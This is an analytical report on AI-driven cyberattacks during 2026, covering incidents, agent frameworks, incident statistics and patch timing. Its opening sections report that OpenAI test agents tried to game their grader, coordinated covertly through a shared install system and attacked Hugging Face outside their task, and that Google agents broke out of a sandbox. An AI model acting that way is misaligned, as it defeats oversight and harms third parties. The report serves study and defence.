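*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow an attack. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used to install software. On the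 evening of 8 July, one agent began using that system as a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the automatic grader to check the record of their work too, and to reject answers reached in the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the grader worked, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

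The figures are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flagged it. But the investigators had the messages themselves, so there is little doubt that the agents under investigation coordinated.

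In the earlier cases, people used AI to get something they wanted, but nobody wanted this attack. More than two years of reports on how criminals and state groups used chatbots gave no sign of it, because those reports describe what customers ask for. The usual remedy, banning the account, does not help when the account belongs to the developer. The only signs were inside OpenAI, where activity leading up to the attack went back to 26 June and earlier incidents had occurred during training. Other companies had no way of learning from them.

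According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and the public learned the cause only on 21 July, when OpenAI said its own test was responsible. Until then, Hugging Face had to defend itself as it would against a criminal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that when Hugging Face first turned to a closed model for help, the model refused because of its safeguards, so Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

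Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traced Google's incidents to the same defects in test environments that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If four leading developers had the same weakness, the cause was probably common industry practice rather than one careless team.

### How the espionage group's method spread

Human attackers had meanwhile adopted the method that GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, used in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

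One of the attackers was a Russian espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. New detections used to slow attackers down because somebody had to rewrite the tools, but this group could rerun an automated workflow instead.

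The report also describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) who targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws (zero-days) and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and used it to reach the data of about 200 of its customers.

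The attackers in the hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anyone could buy. None of the cases involved Mythos Preview or its successors, so restricting the strongest models had not stopped the method from spreading.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse. They show who can now run such an operation, but not how many people do. The report also says that several attackers ran Claude on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and that the hacktivist did so for a month. The customer pays for this use, and the requests appear in Anthropic's records under the customer's name. Provider telemetry exposed GTG-1002, but it becomes less useful when attackers can hide among legitimate users.

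### Frameworks that anyone can download

A year after GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, attackers could download one, such as PentAGI, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI or Artex. All four began as penetration-testing tools with public code.

Agents have also made mass attacks cheap. On 25 September a hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites and, according to Forlini, had to do nothing more. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, or about $50 per breach. The agents got into about 8% of their targets, compared with 10 to 17% for GTG-1002, but they attacked 40 times as many targets and so had at least 20 times as many victims.

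Other attackers still do much of the work themselves. The security firm TrendAI examined three servers that people attacking Japanese organisations had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how differently they worked:

- One operator had CyberStrikeAI divide the whole job among 44 agents, which probed at least 19 organisations and wrote a report on each in the same format.
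- Another led the attack personally and used a model to speed up planning and the writing of tools. In one intrusion this attacker got into a server that still had its default password.
- A third, whom TrendAI considered experienced, used AI only to help develop scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

The three were active within the same few months, so the more autonomous method had not replaced the others.

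### What followed Artex's removal

Artex was the newest of these frameworks and soon became the most widely deployed. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex was reportedly behind an October incident that compromised the European Commission. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

On 8 October the developer removed Artex from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and said that it would no longer be open source. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

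The number in that headline comes from the security company Intezer. Users control Artex through a web console, which many leave visible to the whole internet. Intezer counted 8,427 of these exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new ones rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

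The number of these consoles does not measure the number of attacks, because many belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and a console that moves to a new internet address counts twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less.

It is also doubtful that the removal caused the growth. Intezer had found 831 consoles from before the removal, and if June and July were as quiet as August, most of those date from the five or six weeks just before 8 October, which would mean use was already climbing steeply. News of the intrusions probably made the tool better known. The removal did not stop the growth, as Toner's argument about restriction would predict for software that people have already copied.

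ThreatBook, which acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September, discontinued the tool in late November because attackers were abusing it. At least one of those attackers had already moved to a modified version of Artex.

### An internet provider and five Swiss organisations

That attacker had broken into an internet service provider, which Microsoft did not name when it described the case on 1 December. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker was reading subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, and then placed backdoors on three connected servers within 13 minutes. Whenever a login or connection failed, the attacker changed something in the next attempt. Several parts of the operation ran at the same time.

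Microsoft inferred the use of AI because the compromised machines communicated with a server that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console. Microsoft could not tell which actions the AI had taken and which a person had taken. The attack's speed and constant adjustments are consistent with an AI agent, but a skilled person with good scripts can also work quickly, so nobody can say with much confidence how autonomously the AI acted.

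Switzerland reported its first confirmed attacks with AI agents in the last week of November. There were five, and four succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland include suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Two of these succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that nobody knows who was responsible, and that the victims came forward voluntarily within a few days of one another.

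The rate of four successes in five attempts is misleading, because organisations may never notice the attacks they repel and have less reason to report them than successful ones. In its first notice, two days before its director gave that figure, the Swiss agency said that the agents had got in every time.

In early November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Switzerland confirmed three such attacks before the end of the month. The British warning may have been about attacks that interrupt a service, and the Swiss attacks caused no major interruption. They are still important because someone who can copy files from a utility's office network has already completed the first stages of a more harmful attack.

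### Google's November report: from patch to break-in

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the year's strongest claim about autonomy. The same day, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), published in CyberScoop, described the system behind the attack. Google's researchers had found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed, and named it "exploit_agent".

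The system watches widely used web software. When a vendor publishes a patch, agents compare the code before and after, infer which flaw the patch fixes and write an exploit for it. They then run the exploit against organisations that have not yet installed the patch. According to Google, nobody has to approve any of these steps.

Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

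A comparison with GTG-1002's campaign, the most autonomous attack by human adversaries known in late 2025, shows what had changed.

| | GTG-1002, September 2025 | exploit_agent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Claude searched targets that the operators had picked | Agents worked out flaws from each new patch |
| Decision to break in | An operator approved it | The system went ahead automatically |
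| Models | Claude | Several leading models, and others on the attackers' own machines |
| Targets | About 30, mostly large companies and government agencies | Chiefly French media, entertainment and education websites |
| How it came to light | Anthropic's usage records | An exposed server |

The system is therefore new in that it goes from finding a flaw to breaking in without approval, and repeats the process for every patch. As recently as September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had called even malware that queried a language model while running "still nascent".

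People still built exploit_agent and supplied the keys to the models. Users enter those keys in its settings, where a comment reads "right here, not in the chat". Vendors had already fixed the flaws it exploited. Google thinks attackers may find exploiting patched flaws more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look.

Whether it was the first fully automated attack depends on the definition. No person directed the July attack on Hugging Face either, but a company's test agents carried it out. The hacker who targeted 1,200 websites in September also left the agents to work alone. Google claims only that this was the first time it had identified threat actors who automated everything from discovering the flaw to exploiting it.

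It is harder to say how well the system worked. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. The same server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from more ordinary methods.

Google also found attackers using the downloadable frameworks. One attacker ran Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia with a customised version of PentAGI between late August and early October. In live intrusions, these tools automated separate steps and did less than exploit_agent.

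### Familiar weaknesses and noisy attackers

Eight days after Google's report, Britain's NCSC described the same development much more calmly. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved agentic attack frameworks. The NCSC blamed the rise on attackers combining freely available frameworks with either cheap, capable open-weight models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

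The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought a typical attacker could already have obtained everything the frameworks' tools provided. The advantage was speed, thoroughness, low cost and an ability to learn immediately from failure. Martin reports that the agency believes established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

This agrees with Google's report more than the tone suggests. Exploit_agent also targets known flaws, and John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems with "much greater speed and scale". TrendAI reached the same view in Japan, writing that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

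There are exceptions. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report was collecting zero-days, and the French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The attack worked against at least four sites. The NCSC's statement covers weaknesses it has seen attackers exploit, and the NCSC would not see a flaw that a group has found and is keeping for later.

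The NCSC also called the attacks noisy, meaning that agents try so many things so quickly that they are easy to detect. Google said the same about its cases. CSIRT Italia, the Italian government's computer security response team, warned in its bulletin that week that each action on its own looks like normal traffic, according to The Hacker News. These observations can both be true, because thousands of login attempts in an unusual order look suspicious even if each one looks innocent, so a defender has to watch the whole pattern.

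Somebody also has to be watching when an attack happens. The intruder at the internet provider took 13 minutes to plant backdoors on three servers, and Italian investigators saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. A small company that reviews its security alerts in the morning could have a complete record of an attack but see it only after the attack had ended overnight. The AI-run attacks that agencies notice are also a poor guide to the rest, because agencies are less likely to notice quiet ones. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might prioritize stealth.

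### Number, speed, autonomy, skill and damage

The number of attacks with AI agents almost certainly rose in the autumn. The NCSC, the Swiss agency and CSIRT Italia all reported an increase within one week, based on their own cases. It is unclear how large the increase was, because the description "marked" gives no figure and victims were also becoming more likely to recognise and report such attacks. The Swiss agency said that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October, but this does not measure the number of attacks.

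The evidence for speed is better, since investigators can read the times from a victim's records. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September research in which attackers took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A campaign that probably used AI-written exploits began hitting hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Riley reports that in one of these organisations the attackers gained control of the whole network within minutes of getting in. These are striking cases rather than averages, and some human intruders were fast too, but several unconnected investigators have now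 found similarly fast attacks.

Attackers have also given AI agents more autonomy, since exploit_agent ran without the approvals that GTG-1002 had kept. The autonomy of a typical attack is much less certain, because TrendAI found three different levels on three servers and Microsoft could not determine the level even after a detailed investigation.

The skill that attackers need is different from the skill their attacks display, and the first has clearly fallen. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's September report, AI had removed the advantage that state-sponsored hackers held over lone criminals. Anthropic's earlier misuse study of 832 banned accounts likewise found that technical ability no longer set the most dangerous users apart. Experience still helps, as the careful operator in TrendAI's third case shows.

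There is much less evidence that the attacks themselves have become more ingenious. The agencies mostly describe old methods used at a higher rate, and Google found that most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed October's PHP patches did not work. The "major step change" that the National Cyber Security Centre announced in December was in test results, not in attacks. The zero-days in Anthropic's report suggest that some attackers are starting to use the capabilities seen in tests.

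Reported damage has grown least. Some of the British incidents took online services down. In October, agents attacked OpenCode, an AI programming platform, affecting 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. The theft of Mexican government data earlier in the year was far larger, and people directed that attack throughout. So far, greater autonomy has led to more victims but not to more destructive individual attacks.

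This may reflect the attackers' goals more than their capabilities. At an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They were there to steal data for ransom, and Anthropic does not report that they tampered with the chargers.

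## What the incident counts show and what they miss

Individual cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of them, listed 289 on 17 November 2026. Its creator, the security writer Daniel Miessler, writes in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
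|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"AI did attack work" covers 67 semi-autonomous attacks and 25 that the AI ran on its own. In the other 197 incidents, the AI assisted a person.

### What counts as an incident

Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has reported publicly, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. Miessler grades the evidence for AI use as "confirmed", "strong" or "suspected". In the 146 confirmed entries, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts. In the 110 strong entries, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that looks machine-written. The 33 suspected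 entries have thin evidence, sometimes only the attacker's own boast.

An entry can count as "confirmed" on the basis of an AI company's statement about its own records, without a check by a second party. Of the 289 entries, 201 rest on one independent publisher, only 57 have two or more, and 31 come solely from incident databases, which have weaknesses of their own. MIT, for example, warns users of its tool for exploring the AI Incident Database that the database relies on submissions and that a language model classified the incidents.

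The list also includes deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's voice or face. All five entries for 2023 are of this kind, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, so the list contains almost no attacks on computer systems for that year. Judging by their titles, at least ten of the 27 entries for 2024 are also deepfake fraud.

Each operation counts as one incident, whatever its size. A faked call from a chief executive that fooled nobody and September's campaign against 1,200 websites each add one to the total. The count therefore doesn't show how many more victims one attacker can now reach.

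Other trackers use different criteria for what to include. EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, deliberately leaves out many criminal ransomware attacks on companies. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) tracks agents that act without authorisation. July's break-in at Hugging Face would fit better there than in a list of attackers who used AI.

### How fast the count is growing

The 2026 figures cover 321 days, so they need scaling up before a comparison with 2025:

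all incidents: 177 × 365 ÷ 321 = 201

AI did attack work: 79 × 365 ÷ 321 = 90

The doubling time in months then follows from the ratio between the two years:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(2026 figure ÷ 2025 figure)

The ratio for all incidents is 201 ÷ 80 = 2.5, which gives a doubling time of 9.0 months. The ratio for incidents in which AI did attack work is 90 ÷ 13 = 6.9, which gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. The 4.3 months is close to the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks that models can do, but this is probably a coincidence, because an increase in task length doesn't lead to a fixed number of extra news reports.

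The incident total doubled every 4.9 months between 2023 and 2024, but growth slowed to a doubling every 7.7 months between 2024 and 2025. Almost two thirds of the latest increase comes from attacks in which AI carried out attack tasks.

These doubling times depend heavily on assumptions about reporting.

| Assumption | All incidents | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| The counts as published, with 2026 scaled up | 9.0 months | 4.3 months |
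| Late reports add another 20% to 2026 | 7.5 months | 3.9 months |
| An attack in 2026 was twice as likely to be reported as one in 2025 | 36 months | 6.7 months |
| AI did attack work in 23 incidents in 2025, not 13 | 9.0 months | 6.1 months |

The third row matters most because reporting could easily have doubled. In 2026 investigators knew what to look for and editors wanted the stories. If attacks had become two and a half times as likely to be reported, that alone would account for the whole rise in the total. The faster growth in attacks run by AI is harder to explain this way, since reporting would have had to improve almost sevenfold. But that growth starts from only 13 cases, so chance alone means the doubling time could be anywhere between about three and six months. There is also no earlier growth rate to compare it with, because the count before that was zero.

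A few publishers also strongly influence the early totals. Eight of the 27 incidents in 2024 come from two disclosures, one by Microsoft and OpenAI in February and one by OpenAI in October. If OpenAI had described three more hacking groups that autumn, the year's total would have been 11% higher.

What counts as news has also changed. In February 2024, a Russian spy asking ChatGPT about radar made headlines. By late 2026 few companies would publish that, so the share of reported attacks in which AI did attack work would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing. But this can't explain most of the change from none in 2024 to 79 in 2026. A security firm that had found an AI running an intrusion in 2024 would have had strong reason to announce it, and that year's models were still failing most apprentice-level hacking tests.

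*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. Miessler's total rose by 196% over the same period. CrowdStrike's phrase describes the attackers, who may use AI for only some of their work, so its count may include attacks carried out without AI.

Counts of cyberattacks overall show no comparable surge. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which counted 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. But by the end of September, the US government had added 246 entries to its catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used, one more than in all of 2025. Experts told Stevenson that better detection, changing disclosure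 rules and incomplete records make it impossible to calculate one overall trend.

AI-run attacks could multiply several times without noticeably changing such totals. One response firm, S-RM, handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), ten times the number on Miessler's list for the whole world. If attackers had used AI in a tenth of S-RM's cases, those cases alone would have equaled the number on the list.

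### Who can see what

Nobody sees a whole attack, and each observer misses something different.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests to its own models | Other companies' models; what happened to the victim |
| Victim | Logins, commands, altered files and their timing | Whether a person, a script or an AI sent the commands |
| Investigator who finds an attacker's server | Instructions, tools and sometimes stolen data | Attackers who secured their servers |

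If attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, the first row disappears. If they rent access instead, only the hosting company may have records. No model is named in 170 of the 289 incidents. The named models probably come disproportionately from companies that look for misuse and publish what they find, so the list is a poor guide to which models criminals prefer.

AI companies' incident counts will probably miss more attacks as open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because attackers can then do more kinds of work where the companies can't see it. A future drop in reports from Anthropic or OpenAI could mean that misuse had fallen, or that attackers had moved to open-weight models on their own hardware. Defenders who assumed misuse had fallen might relax just as attacks became harder to see.

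Attackers who make mistakes are also overrepresented, because a group that locks down its servers and runs its own model may never appear on any list. Hunt.io, Gambit Security, TrendAI and Google all learned how attackers were using AI from material the attackers had left exposed. This is an old problem in security research. Beazley Security describes a campaign to spread password-stealing malware in which the attacker's mistakes let investigators see how the campaign was developed, which they usually cannot do.

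Miessler's second site has the same limit. It tracks 154 freely available frameworks for AI-run hacking, and published reports link 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups. The other 140 may be unused, or their users may not have been caught.

These blind spots probably hide minor uses of AI more often than attacks in which AI did attack work. An agent that tries thousands of logins draws attention, whereas a phishing email that a chatbot polished looks like any other well-written email. The true number of attacks in which AI did attack work is still almost certainly higher than 79, but their share of all AI-assisted attacks is probably well below 45%.

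### Late reports and competing "firsts"

The dates on the list can make warnings look earlier than they were. The British ransomware seller appears under January 2025, when the sales began, but Anthropic did not describe the case until August. The five state-linked groups appear under February 2024, when they were announced, although they were already using ChatGPT before then. For a hospital deciding when to act, only the date of publication counts. Recent months also look quieter than they were. Anthropic's September 2026 report included operations it had disrupted as early as December 2025, which a reader checking the public record in spring 2026 could not have known about.

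Most publishers of incident counts have a commercial interest in what they report. Security firms benefit when customers fear AI attacks, and an AI company can use a dramatic case to advertise its vigilance. But AI companies also have a reason to stay silent, because a company that reports every misuse looks more dangerous than a competitor that never checks. These motives can push the totals up or down, so nobody can correct for them simply by lowering the totals.

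So many reports can announce a "first" partly because each qualifies the claim differently, which means the claims about LAMEHUG, PromptLock, the espionage campaign and exploit_agent can all be true. On 17 November, the day after Google published its claim about exploit_agent, Miessler's list had 25 attacks that AI "ran on its own", many of which presumably met a looser standard than Google's. What the AI did at each stage of an attack is better evidence of when a capability arrived than whether a report calls the attack a "first".

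### Does AI play a part in 84% of ransomware attacks?

CBS News reported a far more dramatic number on 14 October 2026 in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Unlike the headline, the story's first sentence said that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI.

The number comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026). Semperis sells products that protect login systems and help companies recover from attacks. It commissioned a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, all at organisations that had suffered a disruptive ransomware attack, according to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026).

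The 84% combines the 40% of respondents who reported an "AI-based" attack with the 44% who said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. The second group would include a company whose chatbot was tricked into revealing a password, even if the attacker used no AI. The share of victims who said attackers had used AI against them is therefore closer to 40% than to 84%.

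The 40% figure is a share of victims, and the share of attacks that involved AI may be much lower. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, reports that 69% of the organisations suffered more than one successful attack within a year. Suppose 100 organisations suffered four attacks each, and 40 of them had one attack that involved AI. If the survey asked about all of a victim's attacks, 40% of the victims would report AI involvement, but only 40 of the 400 attacks, or 10%, would have involved AI.

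The respondents also probably did not know whether AI was used. Microsoft's investigators could not tell which parts of an intrusion at an internet provider AI had carried out, and an IT manager answering a survey usually has less evidence. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) describes another survey, in which about two thirds of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. That is hard to reconcile with Semperis' survey, in which 40% reported any AI-based attack.

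Semperis (2026) said its survey showed "increases in AI-driven attacks". But it chose its sample differently from the previous year, so the survey is weak evidence of any increase.

A similar number had already been discredited. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The four-person team, two from MIT and two from the security company Safe Security, had collected 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.8%) to groups that used AI.

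The paper lists eight such groups, whose attacks add up to 2,272 of the 2,811 collected. The 80.8% is therefore the eight groups' share of all the attacks, including any in which they used no AI. If LockBit, which accounts for 815 attacks, were taken off the list, the share would fall to 52% (1,457 of 2,811). The paper also used the term "AI" loosely. It called WannaCry and NotPetya "AI-powered", though both were worms from 2017 that spread automatically by following fixed instructions.

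SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* still repeated the claim, telling security professionals that AI was "today's norm in ransomware attacks". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper after criticism from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins and from Kevin Beaumont, who later criticised Anthropic's espionage report too. MIT said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

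Beaumont's main evidence was that incident response firms keep finding the same ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) supports this. Victims traced 26% of incidents to malicious email, 24% to phishing, 23% to stolen credentials and 18% to software flaws. These figures show that attackers still use old ways in, but they are weak evidence on whether AI helped, since AI can write the phishing email. Beaumont went too far in concluding that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*), because Anthropic had by then described the ransomware that the British seller built with Claude.

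Semperis' survey is better evidence than the withdrawn paper because it asked victims about their own attacks and published the breakdown. Neither supports the claim that AI runs most ransomware attacks. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bob McArdle of TrendAI still expected AI to change ransomware significantly within the next year, which suggests that AI was not yet running most attacks.

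### What better reporting would require

The most useful addition would be a denominator. If an incident response firm with 800 cases a year checked every case for signs of AI use, it could publish the share that showed them, along with how many cases it examined and how many it couldn't determine. Repeating this every quarter with the same checklist would show a trend that didn't depend on which incidents journalists chose to cover. The firm's customers would not be typical of all victims, but that bias would stay roughly constant.

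AI companies could do something similar by publishing how many accounts they investigated and how hard they looked, along with their most striking cases. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a rise in reported misuse reflects more misuse or only more investigators.

Each report should also record when the attack started, when it was detected and when it was made public, as well as which steps the AI took and which a person approved. A measure of harm would stop a failed phone call from counting as much as a hundred break-ins. EuRepoC already scores incidents by how long they and their effects last and how critical the targets are.

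The hardest improvement is to combine what the AI company can see of an attack with what the victim can see. Anthropic has made a start by contributing some of its findings to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Matching individual cases would go further, letting investigators compare what the attacker asked the model to do with what happened on the network, and learn which traces in a victim's records reliably indicate an AI agent.

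They would have to do this while many attackers still use commercial models, because only those cases come with both halves of the evidence.

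## Whether defenders have adapted in time

Incident counts can't show whether defenders are keeping up, so it is better to compare how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw with how quickly organisations fix it. Security companies were measuring both before AI agents could break into networks, so their figures also show how well defenders were keeping up when agents gained that ability.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

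Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, calculate an average time to exploit from flaws that attackers have used. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put it at about −7 days for 2025.

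The data on time to patch comes from a large annual study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports on the latest edition, which covers more than 13,000 organisations.

| Verizon's measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
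| Share of flaws in CISA's catalogue that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median number of such flaws an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already used, so these are the ones an organisation should fix first.

Attackers got faster while defenders got slower. But subtracting one figure from the other to get a gap of 50 days would be wrong, because one is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws.

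Patching also still helps when the average time from patch to first attack is negative. Suppose attackers use seven of ten flaws 13 days before the patch and the other three 7 days after it. The average is (7 × −13 + 3 × 7) ÷ 10 = −7 days, yet anyone who patches within a week is safe from attacks on three of the ten. The average is based only on the first attack on each flaw, and most victims are attacked later. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before patches existed, and three more began after the patches came out.

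Verizon's figures suggest that the typical organisation fixed as many flaws as before but had more to fix. The share of flaws fixed fell from 38% to 26%, while the median number needing repair rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying a share by a median is crude, but it gives about 4.2 fixes in both periods. If so, urging staff to patch faster won't help much unless they also get more people, better tools or fewer systems to look after.

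AI probably caused little of this. Most of the fall in time to exploit came before language models were much use to hackers, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they do not cover 2026.

Criminals also found ways to save time without AI. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a second gang, which often deploys ransomware. The median delay before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in. Defenders improved at noticing intruders. In 52% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% a year earlier.

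### Exploited flaws in 2026

The best numbers for 2026 come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which examines flaws and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

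Attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, called this rise marginal, but the 2026 average obscures August's much higher count of 22. The average for the other seven months was 9.4 ((8 × 11 − 22) ÷ 7).

Until July, the monthly zero-day count was only a little higher than before. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The August count was more than twice the highest monthly average from those years, 8.3 in 2023. A single month can't establish a trend, since one group that combines several zero-days in an attack adds several to the count. But the increase fits the timing one would expect if the abilities that laboratories measured in the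 spring were starting to reach attackers.

The growth is clearer in attacks on flaws that vendors had already disclosed. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18, or from roughly 3 to 7 excluding zero-days. Prompt patching can prevent attacks on disclosed flaws.

Patching promptly now means patching within days. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust, which disclosed it in February 2026. One group was attacking customers within four days, and five more were doing so within a week. Although the AI was used for defense, its discovery still put at risk every customer who patched at the median speed.

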